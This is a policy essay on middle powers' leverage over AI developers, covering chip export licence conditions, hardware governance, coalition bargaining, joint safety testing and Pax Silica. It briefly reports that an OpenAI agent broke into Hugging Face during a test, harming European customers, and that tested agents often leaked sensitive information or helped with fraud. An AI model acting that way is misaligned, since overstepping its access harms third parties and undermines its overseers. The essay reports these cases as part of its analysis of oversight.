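Taking over a company is far more provocative than adding a condition to a sale, so a supplier that asked for safety practices might face milder retaliation. But Nexperia's chips are simple, and other firms make similar ones. If a dispute stopped the supply of lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, customers would have almost no other suppliers, and both sides would lose more.

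### Attaching conditions to a chip

A supplier country can make each sale depend on how the buyer behaves instead of cutting the buyer off, and licence conditions are the established way to do this. The January 2026 American rule on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China sets unusually detailed conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The buyer must check its customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter says. For each product, the exporter may send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

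The laboratory tests the chip, not the models that will run on it. A licence could require the buyer to let outsiders evaluate any model it trains on the chips, but the government would still have to find out which models the buyer had trained on them.

Some of that information could come from the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. The table gives Ansari's ratings for four of them and adds location checks, based on G42's plans.

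| Mechanism | What a government could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer uses, and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether the chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates; 95% accurate in tests |
| Electricity monitoring | Roughly how large a cluster is | Usable now, but cannot tell AI from weather modelling |
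| Location checks | Whether the chip is still where the buyer said | G42 has announced plans |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | No working prototype |

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Norway is not in China, but not that it is still in the right building.

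Metering would do more. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip carries about 10,000 small security blocks holding an allowance of computing. When the allowance runs out, the buyer needs a new authorisation. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. That chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and a buyer with access to the chip's internal software might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop proper meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. On that estimate, a government starting now could start relying on them between about 2032 and 2034. By then other countries may be making advanced chips without meters.

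A meter that counts computing operations could show that a company had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without telling anyone. A regulator would then have reason to ask for the test results, since even a perfect meter would not show whether the model is safe.

Importing countries object to such mechanisms because data that a chip sends to its maker could reach the maker's government. Usage records could reveal a ministry's plans or a company's research. If chips stopped working without a new authorisation, a foreign government could shut down computers that a hospital had already bought, and criminals might learn to do the same. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

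The UAE accepted close monitoring because it badly wanted the chips and gained a reputation as a trustworthy buyer. A country seeking guaranteed access would have good reason to refuse a switch-off mechanism, which could be used to cut off that access. It might accept location checks or inspections more easily. Ansari suggests using hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a determined state. An importer could help inspect such hardware but would have no say over a remote switch.

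### Asking for safety in return for supply

The American terms for G42 come closest to requiring safety practices in return for chips, but they address safety only through the words "responsible AI" in an agreement between two companies. It is unclear whether the Dutch, Korean, Taiwanese or Japanese government has ever asked an AI developer for a safety practice in return for supply. These governments' best-known restrictions had other purposes, such as keeping lithography machines from China or putting pressure on Korea over wartime labour.

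These countries would do better to make developers an offer than to threaten them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix to secure memory for its Stargate data centres, so at least one developer already deals directly with Korean suppliers. If Akimitsu is right that buyers fear losing an input far more than paying extra for it, a guaranteed delivery date is worth a lot to a developer when memory is scarce. The Korean government could encourage its firms to give priority to developers that let its AI safety institute test their models before release. Early testing would be a small burden for OpenAI by comparison, and the US government would find it harder to treat a delivery schedule as a hostile act than a threat.

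The Korean firms would have to agree, though, and their larger customers might object. Nvidia would do so if memory meant for its processors went to a developer that had signed a safety agreement, and it buys enough of SK hynix's output to influence the company's decision.

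## Should governments bargain together, and for safety or for access?

A developer that dislikes one government's terms can often build its data centre or release its newest model in another country instead. Governments know this, so they ask for less. They could ask for more if they agreed on common terms, but they would first have to decide whether to seek safety practices or guaranteed access to models, and researchers disagree on which they should choose.

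### Two countries and one data centre

Suppose a developer wants to build one data centre, and countries A and B each have a site. The figures here are invented. Compared with building at home, the developer would save $300 million by building in A or $250 million by building in B. The host country would gain $100 million in jobs and taxes. Both countries want outside testers to examine the developer's models before release. Testing would cost the developer $120 million in staff time and delay. It would be worth $80 million to each country wherever the data centre was built, because people in both countries use the models.

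If A and B bid against each other, neither insists on testing, because a host that did would have to compensate the developer for the $120 million that testing would cost it and would gain only $80 million. They compete with subsidies instead. B can offer up to $100 million, which would make its site worth $350 million to the developer, so A has to offer about $50 million to win.

If the two governments agree to require testing and pay no subsidies, the developer still builds in A, because doing so saves it $180 million compared with building at home.

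| What the countries do | Where the developer builds | Developer's gain | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid against each other | A, without testing | $350 million | $50 million | 0 |
| Keep to common terms | A, with testing | $180 million | $180 million | $80 million |
| B drops the testing requirement | B, without testing | $250 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Keep to common terms, and A pays B $30 million | A, with testing | $180 million | $150 million | $110 million |

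Both countries gain from the agreement, but B would gain slightly more by breaking it, at least until A made a new offer and the bidding started again. A payment from A would remove that incentive. The agreement also has to cover every country with a comparable site. If country C offered one that saved the developer $200 million and asked for no testing, the developer would go there.

European governments have much the same problem. Brookings reports that EU members still compete over where computing centres will be built and who will get the jobs. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants a group of democracies to attract part of a frontier developer's business. He admits in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that every member would have to contribute while only some would get the tax revenue and the leverage. He suggests sharing the tax revenue, which would work like A's payment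 to B.

### The fear of losing a service

A government that makes a costly demand alone also risks losing a service that firms in neighbouring countries keep. Acting together reduces this risk and makes the threat larger. In the earlier example, the developer had reason to refuse a $5 million safeguard because forty similar requests would bring the total cost to $205 million, more than the $200 million it expected to lose from a possible block. If a second country of the same size joined the demand, the expected loss would double to $400 million, and the developer should agree. If three such countries were certain to block it, refusing would cost the developer $3 billion, so it would accept even the worldwide delay that cost $2 billion.

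Each country would still prefer the others to bear the disruption. A country that lifts its block early gets its service back, and it still benefits if the remaining blocks lead the developer to change the model.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of each other in January 2026, but each settled with xAI separately, and only the Philippines got a pledge to disable particular features. xAI could probably have given the other two the same pledge with little extra effort, so they may have missed an easy gain by not asking together.

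### What governments have done together

The AI safety institutes have the longest record of joint work. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At its first meeting in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

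The network has run three joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the latest, in which every member except the United States took part. One group tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better of the two models behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most 35%. The best scores in an earlier, conversation-based exercise reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different. AI models used as judges disagreed with human judges 23% to 28% of the time.

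Governments could not use these results to press a developer, because the organisers replaced the models' names with letters. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test. They found, for instance, that faults in the test environment had affected 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks that agents failed, so a low score can understate a model's ability. The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

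Agreed testing methods could help governments bargain. The British institute's automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, so ten governments testing in turn could delay a release for months. The network could offer developers one test that all its members accept, in return for early access. It has not announced such an offer, and its members would have to trust each other with confidential results.

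Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure supplies for AI, has more money and political attention. By June 2026 it had 24 members, including India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits members to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. It does not require them to test models or report incidents.

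At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement favouring "pro-growth" regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to such policies "over strict regulations". That could make it harder for the signatories to propose strict safety rules.

Pax Silica's practical results are modest so far. Officials have announced an investors' group and a faster customs procedure for AI goods passing through Panama. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

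At the summit, India asked about sudden cut-offs in access. It had joined Pax Silica mainly to get American AI technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An earlier Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, would have required India to apply for licences to buy advanced chips. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's technology ministry, said the Americans had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). During the summit, the American order of 12 June was still keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from customers everywhere. The assurance also doesn't help countries still waiting for a model. Britain belonged to Pax Silica, yet in September the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

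The EU's move to join Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, shows how separate deals can weaken a joint position. Several member governments had already moved ahead on their own, which put pressure on the EU to join, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. France and others first wanted to know whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to regulate.

Joint purchasing has made the least progress. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings. Half a percent of that, €10 billion, would match the public money behind the EU's planned AI computing centres. In June 2026 the Commission proposed that public buyers consider more than price when choosing cloud and AI services, but this would not necessarily change what they buy. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends common procurement standards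 to build collective bargaining power. It expects small regional groups to coordinate more easily than large, diverse ones.

A shared contract clause on incident reports would be a good first step, since it would apply to every bidder and need no new money. The EU's largest joint purchase commitment on AI concerns access rather than safety. In its trade deal with Washington, the EU accepted a target of buying at least $40 billion in American AI chips, and it understands the deal to guarantee its access to them.

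### Leicht's case against bargaining over development

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He thinks market rules amount to regulating development because a developer cannot build a wholly separate model for one market. He expects developers to accept such rules only while they are easy to follow. When a rule becomes a burden, the developer can ask the US government for help.

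Leicht doesn't think a coalition would solve this. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers threaten critical digital infrastructure to force concessions from the United States. He credits them with honesty about how much pressure it would take, but thinks the rewards for defecting would be too great.

He also argues that middle-power governments have little leverage to spare, so advisers who want them to use it for the whole world's safety lose credibility and influence over national policy. He would rather these advisers worked on defences against AI-assisted attacks, the effect on jobs and national AI strategy. Rich countries with unprepared governments may be attractive targets for criminals. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete in putting frontier AI to use.

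The record supports much of this. No host government has made a company retrain a whole model or delay a worldwide release, and Canada dropped its digital tax within two days of an American threat. But British testers got OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen safeguards for users everywhere before release. Leicht could reply that Britain offered help rather than threats, and that the White House was able to interrupt the arrangement. Even so, the British case suggests that outsiders can influence a frontier model when their demand also helps the developer.

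Safe deployment is also hard to separate from development. To defend its banks against AI-assisted hacking, a government needs to know what the newest models can do, preferably before attackers have them. The EU waited five months to test Mythos while large American banks were using it to find security flaws in their own systems. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, the harm reached customers in Europe before the company had deployed anything there. Good defences would help in both cases, but governments would build better ones if developers told them more.

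### Bargaining for access

Leicht's own advice is to import frontier AI on secure terms. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, separates three dangers.

- **Overcharging.** The supplier raises prices or quietly provides a weaker model. A country can protect itself by making its software work with several models.
- **Rationing.** The supplier uses its scarce chips for something else. Buying from providers in several countries helps.
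- **A complete cut-off.** A country can keep its most sensitive work on secure computers at home and help an allied developer such as Mistral to survive as a fallback.

Leicht recommends that governments sign framework agreements with developers, negotiating together where they can. These agreements do not bind the US government, as the June order showed. Leicht had called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. Washington cut off access to Fable 5 within months and restored it after eighteen days, so the cut-off evidently did less damage than he expected. His advice about fallbacks has held up better.

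He has since become more ambitious. He told Reed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, though only part of their spending is for training models. Earlier in the year he had argued that middle powers were very unlikely to reach the frontier, and that a half-funded attempt would waste years. Both views could be right if a project this large is possible and anything smaller would be a waste.

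guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes an easier first step. Middle powers would pool their chokepoints, such as lithography machines and advanced memory, and use them as leverage for access. Forethought's proposal to trade data-centre sites for access uses similar reasoning, with land and power in place of chips.

A coalition would increase the pressure, since a buyer refused by the Dutch could not turn to Korea instead. But a chip embargo would still hurt chipmakers first, and the United States could still retaliate. Brookings advises against treating these supplies as leverage at all, because even framing them that way would invite a confrontation.

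Washington is also in a good position to divide a coalition. Reuters obtained a draft letter in which Washington tells governments that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The letter was apparently aimed at a rival organisation that China launched in July 2026, which Kazakhstan had joined while signing the Pax Silica declaration, but the wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers. It is unclear whether Washington has sent the letter.

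Leicht also argues that countries can gain leverage by hosting computing power. If a group of them could switch off 10% of the computing power that runs the world's models, he says, prices everywhere would jump. By Epoch AI's estimates, only about 18% of AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If the share is similar for the computing power that runs models, the group would need more than half of what the rest of the world hosts, and American companies own much of that.

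### Access in return for security

The United States could also offer other countries guaranteed access to the best AI models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that many countries can manage with "good enough" AI but will want the best models for a few purposes.

The memo gives three reasons for doubt. Many governments do not trust American promises. Some have nothing that Washington wants, whereas India has data and Brazil has energy. Few governments outside the richest countries worry about catastrophic risks as much as about jobs and dependence.

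The trade resembles the one that G42 accepted for chips, and it fits what Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in June about hostile intelligence services. But here the host makes the commitments. It would guard the model, check its users and perhaps report attacks to American officials. These steps make AI safer, but they give the host no right to test a model or learn about a developer's incidents. A host would have to ask for those rights separately, and could reasonably argue that an institute guarding a dangerous model needs to know how that model has misbehaved.

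A promise of access also lasts only as long as the policy behind it. G42's approval to buy chips without a licence, for example, runs for nine months. A country that spends years building secure facilities would want a longer term and notice before any withdrawal.

### Middle powers as certifiers

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, proposes a role that depends less on threats. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims. Trust therefore shifts to the bodies that run audits and issue certificates. Tran argues that "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both powers, can gain influence by supplying that trust.

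The paper's three cases show looser influence, since none of the states certified an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States. South Korea put off choosing a side and won American waivers that let its chipmakers keep equipping their Chinese factories, although by mid-2025 Washington was signalling it might revoke them. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019 that industry groups have adopted. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to turn the debate towards development. Tran calls the work an initial exploration and does not claim that these states followed a deliberate strategy.

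A certifier would need access that the candidates lack. Anthropic refused Singapore early access to its models, and China's draft export controls might require a licence before a foreign institute could receive an unreleased model. Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to let a third country learn secrets that might reach the other. India, Singapore and South Korea have also joined Pax Silica, so Beijing may doubt their neutrality.

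If a fault in the test environment or the choice of judge can change a score as much as it did in the network's tests, a government could easily dispute a certificate it disliked.

A narrower version looks more feasible. A certifier could confirm facts that are easier to check, such as whether independent testers examined a model before release. Singapore's institute could also test Chinese downloadable models and public American ones with the same methods, without anyone's permission. Other countries could use the results even if neither China nor the United States accepted them.

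### Whether access leaves room for safety

In the data-centre example, the developer still gains $180 million after paying for testing, so A and B could also ask for a guarantee of service. If they bid against each other, they get neither the testing nor the guarantee, so competition can reduce a country's leverage more than a second request does.

The two requests often go to different parties, though. A developer can agree to testing and incident reports by itself, but only its government can promise not to cut a country off. That government may want lighter regulation in return, as the statement by the 35 countries suggests. Leicht's plan to attract developers also includes low taxes and exemptions from copyright and data protection rules. He does not propose giving up safety tests, but a government that advertises light rules will find it awkward to add new ones later.

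The UAE obtained chips and a large data centre, and no published term requires anyone to test the models that run there. The EU pursued both safety and access. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 on the understanding that the declaration was not legally binding and did not affect EU rules (Agence Europe). Its powers over AI developers took effect in August, and its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September. Few other governments have a market that a developer would be so reluctant to lose.

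Leverage can also run out. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use a threat only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. A government that threatens to withhold minerals to get access to a model may have no threat left when it wants an incident report. Skilled testers or spare electricity last longer as leverage, because the other side wants more of them after each deal.

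Many governments may not want to use their leverage for safety. According to the memo, debates about AI sovereignty have rarely dealt with large cross-border dangers, and the loss of Fable 5 in June mainly increased fears of an American "kill switch". The memo says this could change if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure.
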